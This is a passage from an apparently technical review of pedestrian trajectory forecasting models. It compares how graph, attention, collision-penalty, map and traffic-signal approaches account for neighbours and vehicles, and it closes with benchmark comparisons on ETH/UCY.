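In a pedestrian graph, the nodes are people, and an edge joins two people when one can affect the other's forecast. In *Social-STGCNN*, Mohamed, Qian and colleagues (2020) objected to combining hidden states at all, because the values in them have no clear physical meaning. They also wanted to avoid recurrent decoders, which are slow and pass errors from step to step.

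Social-STGCNN starts from positions. At each observed step, it joins every pair of people by an edge with weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{1}{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert}$$

or zero if the two positions coincide. It adds a link from each person to themselves and rescales the weights so that people in dense spots do not end up with outsized sums. Then it mixes each person's features with those of the others in proportion to the weights, an operation called graph convolution. A second network works along the time axis and outputs all twelve future steps at once, as one bell curve per person and step. The whole model has 7,600 weights, against 264,000 for Social LSTM, and took 0.002 seconds for an inference step that took Social LSTM 1.18.

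Inverse distance is a crude measure of relevance. A friend walking beside a woman, 0.8 metres away, gets a weight of 1.25, while a man heading straight for her from four metres away gets 0.25. Someone a metre behind her counts as much as someone a metre in front.

The edge weight is also the same in both directions, which suits two walkers better than a walker and a driver. Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectron++*, gave the edges a direction. An edge runs from road user $i$ to road user $j$ if

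$$\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert\le d_{S_j}$$

where $S_j$ is the class of the one being influenced (car, bus or pedestrian, for example) and $d_{S_j}$ is how far members of that class perceive. Salzmann and colleagues reason that a driver looks much further ahead than someone walking on the pavement. Suppose, for illustration, that the range is 30 metres for drivers and 10 for pedestrians. When a car is 20 metres from the woman, she can affect its forecast but it cannot affect hers. As with Social LSTM's neighbourhoods, a range set too short would hide a fast car until too late.

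Trajectron++ combines neighbours in two stages. It first sums the states of all neighbours of the same class, because a sum preserves their count. A small LSTM for each kind of edge, such as pedestrian to bus, then processes these sums over time. The model uses attention only in the second stage, to weight the classes against each other. It can therefore give cars more weight than pedestrians, but it cannot give one pedestrian more weight than another.

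The decoder chooses among 25 learned modes of behaviour, which can represent broad alternatives such as turning or going straight. It then forecasts velocities for pedestrians, and accelerations and steering rates for vehicles. It computes positions from these, so a forecast car cannot slide sideways. The edges allow a neighbour to affect the forecast, but they do not guarantee that the trained network uses them. Later researchers tested whether it does.

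### Attention across people and time

The models so far handle time and people in separate stages. A history encoder compresses the man's path before the model compares it with the woman's, and may lose the moment when he began to veer. To avoid this loss, *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) applies attention to people and time together.

AgentFormer puts every observed position of every person into one sequence, so three people observed for eight steps give 24 elements. When the model forecasts where one person will be at step 15, it can directly use another person's position at step 3, with a separate weight for each person at each step. Attention therefore takes more computation, since 50 people give 400 elements and 160,000 pairs.

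Plain attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the model has to be told when each element occurred and to whom it belongs. A time stamp attached to each element solves the first problem. Numbering the people would be a poor solution to the second, because the numbers would be arbitrary and the model might learn that person 3 behaves differently from person 5. Yuan and colleagues instead trained two sets of query and key matrices:

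$$\text{score}(a,b)=\begin{cases}q_a^{\text{self}}\cdot k_b^{\text{self}} & \text{if elements } a \text{ and } b \text{ belong to the same person}\\ q_a^{\text{other}}\cdot k_b^{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model can thus learn to relate the woman's future to her own past in one way and to someone else's past in another. It can also apply a distance limit. If two people are further apart than the limit at the last observed step, the model sets the score between them to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero.

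The table compares these models. A link is one-way if the first person can affect the second person's forecast but not the reverse.

| Model | Which neighbours count | How it weights them | One-way links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | Those inside the target's grid | Equally, summed by cell | No: two people are in each other's grids or in neither |
| Social GAN | Everyone in the scene | Largest value at each place | Possible, if one person's values never reach the maximum |
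| Social-STGCNN | Everyone in the scene | Inverse distance | No |
| Trajectron++ | Those within the target's perception range | Sum within a class, attention between classes | Yes, between classes with different ranges |
| AgentFormer | Everyone, or those within a distance limit | Attention to each person at each step | No, but the two weights can differ |

### Marginal and joint forecasts

A model can take account of every neighbour and still produce incompatible forecasts. Suppose scaffolding narrows the pavement so that only one person can pass at a time. A woman reaches it from one end as a man with a pushchair reaches it from the other. She goes first half the time, and he goes first the other half.

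A marginal forecast gives probabilities for what one road user will do. For the woman and the man alike, the correct marginal forecast is a 50 per cent chance of going first and a 50 per cent chance of waiting. A joint forecast gives a probability for each combination of their actions. If a planner has only the two marginal forecasts and multiplies them, it gets the probabilities in the last column below.

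| Woman | Man | Correct joint forecast | Product of marginal forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | Waits | 50% | 25% |
| Waits | Goes first | 50% | 25% |
| Goes first | Goes first | 0% | 25% |
| Waits | Waits | 0% | 25% |

Both marginal forecasts are perfectly accurate, yet their product puts 25 per cent on a collision in the passage and another 25 per cent on a stand-off. In symbols,

$$P(Y_1,Y_2\mid X)\neq P(Y_1\mid X)\,P(Y_2\mid X)$$

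where $X$ stands for all the observed paths. Better input does not close this gap. The model may know exactly where the man is, and that may be the very reason it gives the woman a 50 per cent chance of waiting.

A driver who only needs to know whether a pedestrian will step into the lane can use that person's marginal forecast. A joint forecast matters when the question involves two people, such as whether the gap between them will stay open long enough for a delivery robot to pass. Checking every combination of separate forecasts soon becomes impractical, since five people with 20 forecasts each give 3.2 million combinations. A joint model can instead produce 20 forecasts of the whole scene.

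The usual scores do not detect incompatible forecasts. When evaluators pick the best of $K$ predicted paths for each person separately, they may take one pedestrian's path from a scene in which she goes first and another's from a scene in which he goes first. With a joint score, they must pick one scene for everyone.

A model can forecast everyone in a single pass without producing a joint forecast. Social-STGCNN forecasts everyone at once but outputs a separate bell curve for each person, and some of the examples Mohamed and colleagues show contain sampled paths that collide. Trajectron++ selects a mode of behaviour for each road user separately. In Social LSTM, each person's forecast responds to the forecast positions of others, but only one step later.

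AgentFormer links the futures more closely. It gives each person a latent code, a short list of numbers that stands for an unobserved intention such as going first. During training, an encoder receives everyone's recorded future and infers all the codes together. During forecasting, those futures are unavailable, so a sampler proposes sets of codes based on the observed paths. The decoder then uses all the codes and can attend to the positions it has already forecast for everyone. If the woman's path enters the passage at step 10, the man's path can slow down at step 11. This design makes compatible futures easier to produce but does not rule out overlapping ones. Some road traffic models instead forecast road users in the order they are likely to pass.

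### Directions, companions and oncoming strangers

Learned weights and hidden states are hard to interpret, so several teams have returned to quantities that a person can read. *SocialCircle* (Wong, Xia and You, 2023) divides the space around the target into wedge-shaped sectors and records the neighbours' average distance, direction and speed in each. It then attaches this description to the target's path and passes both to an existing forecaster, replacing that forecaster's own interaction encoder.

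Averaging the distances within a sector can give a distance at which nobody is standing. For example, one person at one metre and another at nine metres average to five metres. Speed is measured as the distance between a neighbour's first and last observed positions, without a direction, so a person walking towards the target can be indistinguishable from one walking away. The sectors are also aligned with the axes of the map, as Social LSTM's grid is.

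*Who Walks With You Matters* (Zou, Wong and colleagues, 2024) aligned the regions with the target's walking direction and added the neighbours' headings relative to it. For neighbours in the 180 degrees ahead, the model averages distance, relative heading and speed, separately on the left and right. For those behind, whom the target might hear but not see, it uses only distance. When one pedestrian follows another, the model therefore uses more information about the leader to predict the follower than it uses about the follower to predict the leader.

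Zou and colleagues also separated companions from strangers, because people who walk together stay close while strangers keep apart. Mohamed and colleagues cite an estimate that 70 per cent of pedestrians walk in groups. To identify companions, Zou's model adds up the distances between two people over all the observed steps and compares the total with a threshold. A friend who stays 0.8 metres away for eight steps has a total of 6.4 metres, while a stranger who approaches from eight metres to one metre, a metre per step, has a total of 36 metres. The model passes companions' full paths to a separate encoder and summarises everyone else by region. But strangers in a dense crowd or a queue may stay close enough to count as companions.

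*SocialCVAE* (Xiang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its forecasts using anticipated collisions, another quantity that people can interpret. The model first makes a rough forecast of the target's next step and assumes that each neighbour keeps its current velocity. From the closest distance $d$ between the two during that step, it computes a penalty $e^{1-d/d_s}$, where $d_s$ is a scaling constant. With $d_s$ at one metre, the penalty is 1.65 at half a metre and 0.14 at three metres. The model enters the penalties on a small map around the target, at the neighbours' predicted positions, and uses the map to adjust the rough forecast. The penalty resembles the repulsion in the social force model, but a network learns how people respond to it.

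Two models from 2026 identify different kinds of interaction in the data. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (Shi, 2026) sorts every pair of people at each time step into one of three categories, based on their relative position and velocity. The network learns these categories without labels while it learns to forecast. An extra loss term pushes pairs to have similar features within a category and different features across categories.

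To find out what the categories mean, Shi compared them with simple situations. One category occurred mostly when two people approached each other at close range, and another mostly when they walked side by side. The third was spread fairly evenly over all the situations, which Shi interprets as little or no interaction. The categories need not be mutual, since one person may be avoiding someone who is already walking away. These labels are interpretations of geometry. Shi also writes that the extra loss term improves accuracy, but in the paper's own comparison of single forecasts, the average ADE was higher with the term (0.46 metres) than without it (0.41 metres).

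Social Graph Mamba, from August 2026, returns to a formula for the edge weights. Nguyen and Liu add three terms:

$$w_{ij}=e^{-d^2/2}+0.5\,\max(0,\cos\theta)+\frac{2}{\mathrm{TTC}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres, $\theta$ is the angle between the two walking directions, and TTC is the time-to-collision, or how long two people would take to collide if both kept their present motion. The model estimates TTC as $d$ divided by their relative speed, uses the last term only for people who are approaching each other, and caps that term at 10. The friend at 0.8 metres now gets 0.73 for closeness and 0.5 for walking the same way, a total of 1.23. The man walking straight at the woman from four metres away, at a closing speed of 2.5 m/s, has a time-to-collision of 1.6 seconds and gets 1.25, whereas under inverse distance the friend had five times his weight.

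Nguyen and Liu also wanted to make forecasting faster. They replaced attention with Mamba, a kind of recurrent network that goes through a list once and adjusts how much of its running state it keeps at each item, much as an LSTM's gates do. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas attention's grows with the square. Because a crowd has no natural order, the model sorts people by the sum of their edge weights and puts the most strongly connected last, when the running state holds the most information about the others. With 50 people, a forecast took 4.3 milliseconds, against 10.7 for the fastest attention-based model in the comparison. Computing the edge weights still involves pairs of people, although the model keeps only the 20 strongest links per person within ten metres.

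The model also finds groups without using labels. It assigns each person a degree of membership in each of several possible groups, and a loss term rewards assignments that keep strong links inside a group. The memberships influence the forecasts, so people in the same group tend to get similar options.

### Diffusion and language models

Diffusion models mainly change the decoder. During training, the model adds random noise to recorded paths and learns to remove it. To forecast, it starts from pure noise and uses the observed paths to guide it as it removes a little noise at a time, until a path remains. Different starting noise gives a different path. Flow matching, a related method, learns a velocity that carries the noise towards a plausible path. Neither method determines how the model accounts for neighbours, because a designer can combine either with pooling, a graph or attention.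 The forecast is joint only if the model removes the noise from everyone's paths together.

In *MUSCLE-NET*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit these methods with handling uncertainty better but note that they usually need more computation to train and run. Their own forecaster instead refines a rough prediction. It uses the pedestrian's pose and bounding box in the camera image and the speed of the car, but no information about neighbours, which shows that newer models do not always include more interaction.

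Forecasters based on language models treat coordinates as text. They convert the observed positions into tokens, the units a language model processes, and generate the future positions token by token, as Graves's network generated handwriting point by point. The input text can also include neighbours' positions and a description of the scene. Attention between tokens then takes the place of the interaction encoder, but the format itself does not prevent two people's predicted paths from colliding.

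### Training against collisions

Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025), in *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, kept Social LSTM's architecture and trained it with a penalty for overlapping forecasts:

$$L=\mathrm{ADE}+\lambda\,\mathrm{CP}$$

The collision penalty CP treats each person as a disc of radius $R$. Whenever two forecast positions are closer than $2R$, it adds $1-d/(2R)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the displacement error.

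Earlier work used a fixed radius of 0.2 metres, which penalises the model for correctly predicting that people in a dense crowd stand closer together than this allows. Alia and colleagues instead estimate the radius from each scene, as half the average distance between all pairs of people less than 0.4 metres apart. In one dense scene, this gave a radius of 0.163 metres. Two forecast positions 0.35 metres apart would then incur no penalty, whereas the fixed radius would add a penalty of 0.125.

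The data come from the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, where a camera filmed an area of 9 by 6.5 metres from above. People moved at 0.62 m/s on average, less than half the usual walking speed. The models used three seconds of observed movement to forecast the next four. Alia and colleagues compared their penalty with no penalty and with an earlier one by Korbmacher and Tordeux, which uses time-to-collision and a fixed radius. Each cell gives the share of forecasts that collide with another forecast, followed by the ADE.

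| Crowd density | No penalty | Time-to-collision penalty | Penalty with adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.6%, 0.499 m | 37.5%, 0.469 m | 22.9%, 0.463 m |
| Medium | 29.2%, 0.345 m | 20.6%, 0.307 m | 12.3%, 0.323 m |
| High | 33.8%, 0.241 m | 19.3%, 0.251 m | 25.5%, 0.239 m |
| Very high | 51.3%, 0.259 m | 38.7%, 0.319 m | 47.4%, 0.238 m |
| Mixed | 39.3%, 0.257 m | 26.1%, 0.288 m | 29.9%, 0.248 m |

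The adaptive penalty reduced collisions in every row without raising the average error. The reduction was large at low and medium density and small in the densest crowd, where the collision rate fell by four percentage points. The abstract gives a reduction of up to 31 per cent, but that is about the average of the five relative reductions, and the largest, at medium density, is 58 per cent.

In the three bottom rows, the time-to-collision penalty prevented more collisions but made forecasts one to six centimetres less accurate. Which penalty is better there depends on what the forecast is for. The adaptive penalty appears to avoid this trade-off partly because Alia and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each dataset to reduce collisions without increasing displacement error. The low-density test contains only 96 paths, so the large drop in that row amounts to 17 fewer colliding forecasts.

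The evaluation still counts any two people less than 0.4 metres apart as colliding, which partly explains why even the lowest collision rates look alarmingly high for a festival, where people rarely walk into each other. Some of the recorded people in the dense scenes also come that close, so a rate of zero would not be realistic there.

The recordings contain only people on foot, so the results provide little evidence about forecasting on streets. The penalty also applies only between pedestrians, so a predicted path that avoids every neighbour can still go through a wall or in front of a car.

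## How vehicles, crossings and traffic signals enter a forecast

Cars and pedestrians move too differently for a forecaster to work well if it treats a car as one more neighbour. A car at 50 km/h covers 5.6 metres in one 0.4-second step. Even braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs two seconds and 14 metres to stop, and it has to turn along an arc. A walker can stop almost at once and turn on the spot. A car is also about 4.5 metres long, so the distance to its centre overstates the gap in front of it by more than two metres.

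Two pedestrians on a pavement work out between themselves who goes first. When a pedestrian meets a driver at a zebra crossing, the law usually decides it, and away from crossings the pedestrian normally waits. The pedestrian has much more reason to keep clear, because a collision may kill them and will probably leave the driver unhurt.

*Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2023) reviews 64 papers that model pedestrians among vehicles. Many extend the social force model. Some replace the circle around a pedestrian with an ellipse around the car, and one lengthens the ellipse ahead of the car as it speeds up. The short range of the repulsive force is a harder problem. In Helbing and Molnár's model, the force is almost zero at three metres, so a simulated pedestrian reacts to a fast car too late and has to swerve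 abruptly. Several teams therefore added a separate rule that projects both paths forward and finds the smallest change of speed or direction that avoids the conflict.

### Separate weights for each kind of pair

Neural networks can learn these differences from data if they know which neighbours are vehicles. The simplest way is to attach a class label to each road user. A typed graph goes further and uses separate weights for each kind of pair. In general form, neighbour $j$ contributes

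$$m_{j\to i}=\phi_{c_j c_i}\big(h_j,\;p_j-p_i,\;v_j-v_i\big)$$

to the forecast of road user $i$. Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their classes, $v_i$ and $v_j$ their velocities, and $\phi_{c_jc_i}$ is a small network trained only on pairs of those classes, in that order. The effect of a car on a pedestrian can then differ from the effect of a pedestrian on a car. Trajectron++ has typed edges of this kind.

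In *Holistic Spatio-Temporal Graph Attention for Trajectory Prediction in Vehicle–Pedestrian Interactions*, Alghodhaifi and Lakshmanan (2023) use a separate small network for vehicle–pedestrian pairs and combine its outputs by max-pooling. LSTMs take the result along with each road user's movement, and graph attention then mixes the hidden states of pedestrians and vehicles. The model uses only past paths, and they tested it at roundabouts and junctions without signals.

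Each extra class increases the data needed. Four classes make 16 ordered pairs, some of which rarely meet. Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2023) recorded a junction in Aschaffenburg, Germany, for *The IMPTC Dataset*. Their released sequences contain 14,190 cars and 1,920 pedestrians but only 17 pushchairs. Wheelchair users are listed as a class but have no tracks, so a network with separate weights for them would have nothing to train those weights on.

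### Time-to-collision

Distance is a poor guide to which vehicles affect a pedestrian. A parked car two metres away may have no effect, while a moving car 20 metres away may determine whether she crosses. Time-to-collision (TTC), which Social Graph Mamba uses to weight pairs of pedestrians, combines distance with speed and direction.

Let $D$ be the position of one relative to the other, $V$ their relative velocity, and $d_{\min}$ the distance that counts as a collision. If both keep their present motion, TTC is the time until the distance between them first falls to $d_{\min}$:

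$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{-D\cdot V-\sqrt{(D\cdot V)^2-\lVert V\rVert^2\big(\lVert D\rVert^2-d_{\min}^2\big)}}{\lVert V\rVert^2}$$

If the expression under the root is negative, the two never come that close. A negative TTC means that they are already moving apart.

Suppose a woman is standing in the lane and a car 20 metres away is approaching at 10 m/s. If both are treated as points, TTC is 20/10 = 2 seconds. With $d_{\min}$ set to two metres, $D\cdot V$ is −200 and the square root term is 20, so TTC is (200 − 20)/100 = 1.8 seconds. The car needs about seven metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 1.3 seconds to stop in time. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, note that conflict studies often class values below about 1.5 seconds as severe and values between 1.5 and 3 seconds as critical.

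If the woman is instead standing on the kerb, three metres to the side of the car's line of travel, the car would pass her at more than two metres. The expression under the root is then negative, so there is no TTC. Nguyen and Liu's simpler estimate, distance divided by relative speed, would still give about two seconds. The exact formula correctly predicts no collision, but the car may be the only reason she is standing there.

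A better measure for her decision is the gap, the time until the car reaches her crossing point. Golchoubian and colleagues' review describes simulations in which pedestrians step out only if the gap exceeds a threshold. Here the gap is two seconds, but she would need 2.6 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane at 1.34 m/s, so she should wait.

### Grids that select neighbours by projected conflict

Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2023), in *Polar Collision Grids*, use TTC to choose the neighbours as well as to describe them. At each step, their model computes the TTC between the target and every other road user and keeps only those below a threshold. It sorts these by the angle between their direction of travel and the target's, with eight sectors in the paper's illustration. For each sector $n$, it stores the value for the most urgent conflict:

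$$G_n=\max_{j\,\in\,\text{sector }n}\big(\mathrm{TTC}_{\max}-\mathrm{TTC}_{1j}\big)$$

With a threshold of five seconds, the car at 1.8 seconds gets a value of 3.2, the difference between the two. A second car on the same heading at four seconds would get only 1.0, so the model would use only the first car. Vehicles and pedestrians have separate grids, each with its own weights, and both grids feed into the target's LSTM.

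Social LSTM's grid would include a friend walking beside a pedestrian but exclude a car 20 metres away, while the collision grid would include the car and exclude the friend. The collision grid also takes timing into account, unlike an earlier graph model that linked road users whose paths cross. For example, a pedestrian and a car will not collide if the pedestrian reaches the point where their paths cross in two seconds and the car reaches it in six.

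The selection rests on the assumption that only road users on a collision course affect the target, which fails for the woman on the kerb. Her vehicle grid would be empty, as it would be on a deserted street, and because she is standing still, she has no direction of travel from which to measure the angles. Similarly, once a pedestrian has slowed down to let a car pass, the projected collision disappears and the car drops out of the grid while the pedestrian is still reacting to it. The LSTM may retain some information about the car from earlier steps.

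Avineri and colleagues instead give the network the TTC values themselves, for up to nine vehicles at each step. They calculate these values from the road users' outlines, so a bus's length and width affect them. The network compresses the 1.6-second history of these values into two numbers, which stay fixed throughout the 2.4-second forecast. If a car starts braking after the last observation, the forecast cannot account for it.

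Missing values are also coded awkwardly. An empty vehicle slot contains a zero, while a vehicle that is not on a collision course gets a large number. A TTC of zero would normally mean an immediate collision, so the network has to learn that zero is harmless but 0.1 is an emergency. The collision grid avoids this by subtracting TTC from the threshold, so that zero means no conflict. Avineri and colleagues nevertheless report lower errors with TTC and crossing information than without them.

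### Maps and crossings

A forecaster can receive the street layout in three main forms.

| Form | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raster image | A picture of the area from above, with lanes or crossings drawn in | Detail depends on pixel size |
| Vectors | Lists of points along each lane, kerb or crossing | Needs a detailed map and an encoder for lists of varying length |
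| Zone indicators | A 1 if the person is inside a given area, otherwise a 0 | Someone has to define the areas at each site |

*MotionPerceiver* (Ferenczi, Burke and Drummond, 2024) uses a raster image of the lanes, covering a square 160 metres on each side. A convolutional network summarises each patch of this image as a list of numbers. If the image were 400 pixels across, each pixel would cover 40 centimetres, about the distance between a person standing on the kerb and one standing in the gutter. VectorNet, which the paper describes as the main alternative, encodes each line separately, then uses a graph to relate the lines to each other. In this form, a rectangular crossing needs only four corner points, which are as precise as the map itself.

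Most driving models use lane markings as their map input, according to Ferenczi and colleagues. Lanes constrain where cars go, but kerbs and crossings are more informative about where pedestrians go.

*SceneAware* (Bai and Shim, 2025) uses a multimodal language model to convert an image of the scene into a mask of walkable and non-walkable ground, and training penalises every forecast position outside the walkable area. The mask suits the squares and pavements of ETH/UCY, where the main obstacles are buildings and walls. A road fits neither category, because people walk on it only in some places and at some times.

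Avineri and colleagues drew four zones by hand at an unsignalised junction in Aachen, one for the zebra crossing and three for places where people cross informally. Each observation has 15 numbers: two coordinates, nine time-to-collision values and four zone indicators. The zone indicators are easy to interpret, but each turns on only when the pedestrian enters its zone, so it does not show in advance that she is heading there. The three informal zones are also specific to that junction, so a model trained on them could not use them on another street.

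### Whose signal the data record

MotionPerceiver also feeds traffic signals to a transformer, a network built from attention layers. It turns each signal into a token, a list of numbers with two parts. The first part encodes the signal's position in 128 numbers, using sines and cosines at 32 frequencies for each of the two coordinates. The second part has a 1 in the place for the signal's current type and zeros elsewhere. Road users and map patches become tokens too.

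The model keeps a running summary of the whole scene and updates it by attention, with queries from the summary and keys and values from the tokens. The signal's influence can therefore depend on its position and on who is nearby. The model receives no further signal tokens during the forecast, so it has to predict any change of lights from earlier observations.

Ferenczi and colleagues note that few forecasters use traffic signals. They attribute this to the lack of good signal data in popular datasets and to the small effect of signals on measured accuracy. These reasons may be connected, since poor signal data would make signals look less useful than they are.

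The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from the self-driving car company Waymo, stores each signal state with the number of the lane it controls, so a forecaster has to infer a pedestrian's signal from the signals for cars. If traffic on the road she wants to cross has a green light, her signal is almost certainly red. If that traffic has a red light, her signal may be green, but it may also be red to let other cars turn across her path, or because nobody has pressed the button.

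The lane signals have also had faults, which Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) set out to correct in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*. Waymo improved the alignment of the signals' time stamps in October 2024, but according to its release notes, the motion prediction leaderboards use an earlier version.

A drone camera looking straight down cannot see which traffic light is on. For *SIND* (2022), Xu, Shao and colleagues placed a second camera on the pavement at a junction in Tianjin, China, and recorded the states of eight traffic lights. In seven hours they counted 698 bicycles and 1,072 motorcycles running a red light, against 29 cars. A forecaster who knew the state of every light would therefore still be uncertain about who would obey it. The violation counts do not cover pedestrians.

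*SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor dataset, which covers six signalised junctions in four Chinese cities and matches signal timing to about 53,000 tracks. The paper's comparison table also lists INTERACTION, an older drone dataset, as having signal data, but Xu and colleagues found none in it.

IMPTC records pedestrian signals. The documentation by Hetzel and colleagues lists six signal groups for vehicle lanes and three for the pedestrian crossings. IMPTC records the signals once per second and road users' positions 25 times per second. The recorded start of a green light can therefore be off by up to a second, in which time a pedestrian walks 1.3 metres.

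The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Intersection Safety Challenge Stage 1B Training Data* include signal timing and any pedestrian calls to the signal controller. A call, typically made by pressing a button, can show, before someone moves, that they want to cross. But the 1,104 training runs were staged at a test junction, so they provide limited evidence of how people behave on ordinary streets.

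A vehicle could also read the pedestrian signal with its own camera. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* labels pedestrian and bicycle lights separately from those for cars, so a detector can be trained to tell them apart. But pedestrian lights normally face the people waiting to cross, so an approaching car may not have a clear view of them.

### Waiting at a red light

The value of the signal is clearest when a pedestrian is standing still. Suppose the woman has been waiting at a red light for longer than the 3.2 seconds that the model observes. Her eight observed positions are identical, so the constant velocity model predicts that she will stand still for the next 4.8 seconds.

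If her light turns green two seconds into the forecast and she sets off at once at 1.34 m/s, she will be 3.75 metres into the road by the end. The FDE is then 3.75 metres and the ADE 1.25 metres. If the light turns green ten seconds later, both errors are zero. The observed path is the same in both cases, so no model can distinguish them from that path alone.

Hetzel and colleagues point out that models based only on past motion react to an action already in progress instead of anticipating it. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) criticises trajectory models for leaving out waiting at crosswalks. Neighbours may help a little, since a model could learn that others will follow once one person sets off, but it has no such cue for the first person to leave.

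Average error can hide this weakness. If the woman waits through a 40-second red light and the forecast starts at a random moment, the light will turn green within 4.8 seconds only 12 per cent of the time. Predicting that she will stay still is right the other 88 per cent of the time, so a model can score well on waiting pedestrians without ever predicting that one will start to cross.

A model needs to know both the colour of a traffic light and the time remaining before it changes, because a red light may have one second left or 30. At a junction with a regular cycle, the time since the last change can replace the time remaining. In *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, Oh and Peng (2019) supply the colour and the elapsed time to a model of drivers, and the same inputs would make sense for pedestrians.

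Signal timing is informative about when people cross, even if they cross on red. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018) analysed when the first person in a group stepped off the kerb. Among those who left on red, the chance of leaving was almost zero just after the light turned red and rose as green approached.

### Crossing intention from images, pose and head direction

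Where there is no traffic signal, or no record of it, a person's appearance may give some warning that they will cross. Crossing-intention models use camera images, or features extracted from them, to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods for Urban Scenarios* (Zhang and Berger, 2023) reviews 17 papers on intention, 44 on trajectories and six on both.

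Most intention models output one probability, $q$, that the person will cross. Training typically minimises

$$L=-y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person crossed and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.36 if she crosses and 1.20 if she does not.

The word "intention" is somewhat misleading here. Zhang and Berger found that many studies use it to mean what the pedestrian did next, because intentions are difficult to label. A woman who wanted to cross but waited for a car would count as not crossing. One team instead asked several people to watch videos and judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, then averaged their answers. Those labels distinguish wanting to cross from crossing, but they are still observers' guesses.

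Body pose gives a forecasting model more information than a pedestrian's position alone. Hetzel and colleagues describe earlier work that represents a person by 17 body joints, so that a model can detect a lean or a raised foot before the person's position changes much. Head direction may show whether a pedestrian has seen a car, though looking at the car does not by itself mean that she will give way to it. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior* describes a model that combines head direction with the distance to the vehicle to predict whether an approaching pedestrian will stop at the kerb.

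An intention forecast doesn't specify when or where a pedestrian will cross. Two pedestrians can both have a 90 per cent chance of crossing, one immediately and the other in four seconds, and a driver would need to respond to them differently. Some models therefore predict both intention and path. They either share one encoder between the two tasks or use the predicted intention to refine the path.

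### Forecasts that depend on the vehicle's plan

Many camera-based models also use the speed of the car carrying the camera, known as the ego vehicle. Golchoubian and colleagues point out in their review that this input may only correct for the camera's own movement, rather than model interaction between the car and pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian stands still three metres to the side of the camera's path while the car approaches at 10 m/s. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, she appears 150 pixels from the centre of the image when she is 20 metres ahead, and 300 pixels from it one second later, when she is 10 metres ahead. A model that predicts positions in the image needs the car's speed to predict this shift, even if pedestrians ignore cars completely.

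Past speed also leaves out what the car is about to do. A planner comparing braking with driving on needs a separate forecast for each option, $P(Y_1\mid X,u)$ instead of $P(Y_1\mid X)$, where $u$ is the car's planned motion.

Suppose the woman crosses 90 per cent of the time if the car brakes and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. If drivers in the training data braked in half of such encounters, a forecast that ignores the car's plan gives a 50 per cent chance of crossing in both cases. The planner would overestimate how likely she is to cross if the car does not brake and underestimate how likely she is to cross if it does.

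Trajectron++ can take the ego vehicle's planned path as an input. In other approaches, the modeller specifies by hand how the pedestrian's motion depends on the vehicle. One model in the Golchoubian review describes the pedestrian's motion in coordinates that move with the car, with the car's speed as a variable that a planner can change. Others treat the encounter as a game in which the pedestrian can continue, slow down or change direction, and the car can continue or slow down. The modeller sets a payoff for each combination. One side moves first, anticipating the other's best reply. The forecast depends heavily on the payoffs.

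Learning the dependence from recorded traffic carries a different risk, because drivers decide what to do partly by looking at the pedestrian. Imagine 100 encounters with a woman standing at the kerb. In 50, she is chatting and does not want to cross, and every driver carries on. In the other 50, she wants to cross. Drivers brake in 40 of these, and she crosses. In the remaining ten, they carry on, and she waits eight times and steps out twice.

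She stepped out in two of the 60 encounters in which the car carried on, or 3 per cent. But in the ten of those encounters in which she wanted to cross, she stepped out twice, or 20 per cent of the time. A planner that relied on the 3 per cent would badly underestimate the danger of driving on towards someone who wants to cross. The model needs inputs that help it tell whether she wants to cross, such as her head direction, her pose or the state of her signal.

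## Benchmark comparisons in pedestrian areas

The simplest way to measure what neighbours contribute is to train the same network with and without information about them and compare the errors. In the original Social LSTM results, pooling cut the average error by 39 per cent. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on ETH/UCY in 2018, they found no gain.

### Social GAN with and without pooling

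Gupta and colleagues re-ran Social LSTM alongside a plain LSTM, and tested their own Social GAN with and without its pooling layer. The table gives the ADE in metres over 4.8 seconds. The errors in the two LSTM columns are for one forecast per person, and those in the two Social GAN columns are for the best of 20.

| Scene | LSTM | Social LSTM | Social GAN, no pooling | Social GAN, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
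| ETH | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Hotel | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Univ | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Zara1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Zara2 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Pooling made both averages slightly worse, and Hotel was the only scene where it helped. The largest loss was on Univ, a crowded campus where a pooling layer should have had the most interactions to use. The results fall far short of a 39 per cent gain, but they do not show that pooling does harm, because differences of two or three centimetres in the average may be due to chance in training.

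Gupta and colleagues suspect that Social LSTM did worse here because it was not trained on simulated crowds. If they are right, the 1,536 pedestrians they counted in ETH/UCY may be too few for a network to learn how people react to each other.

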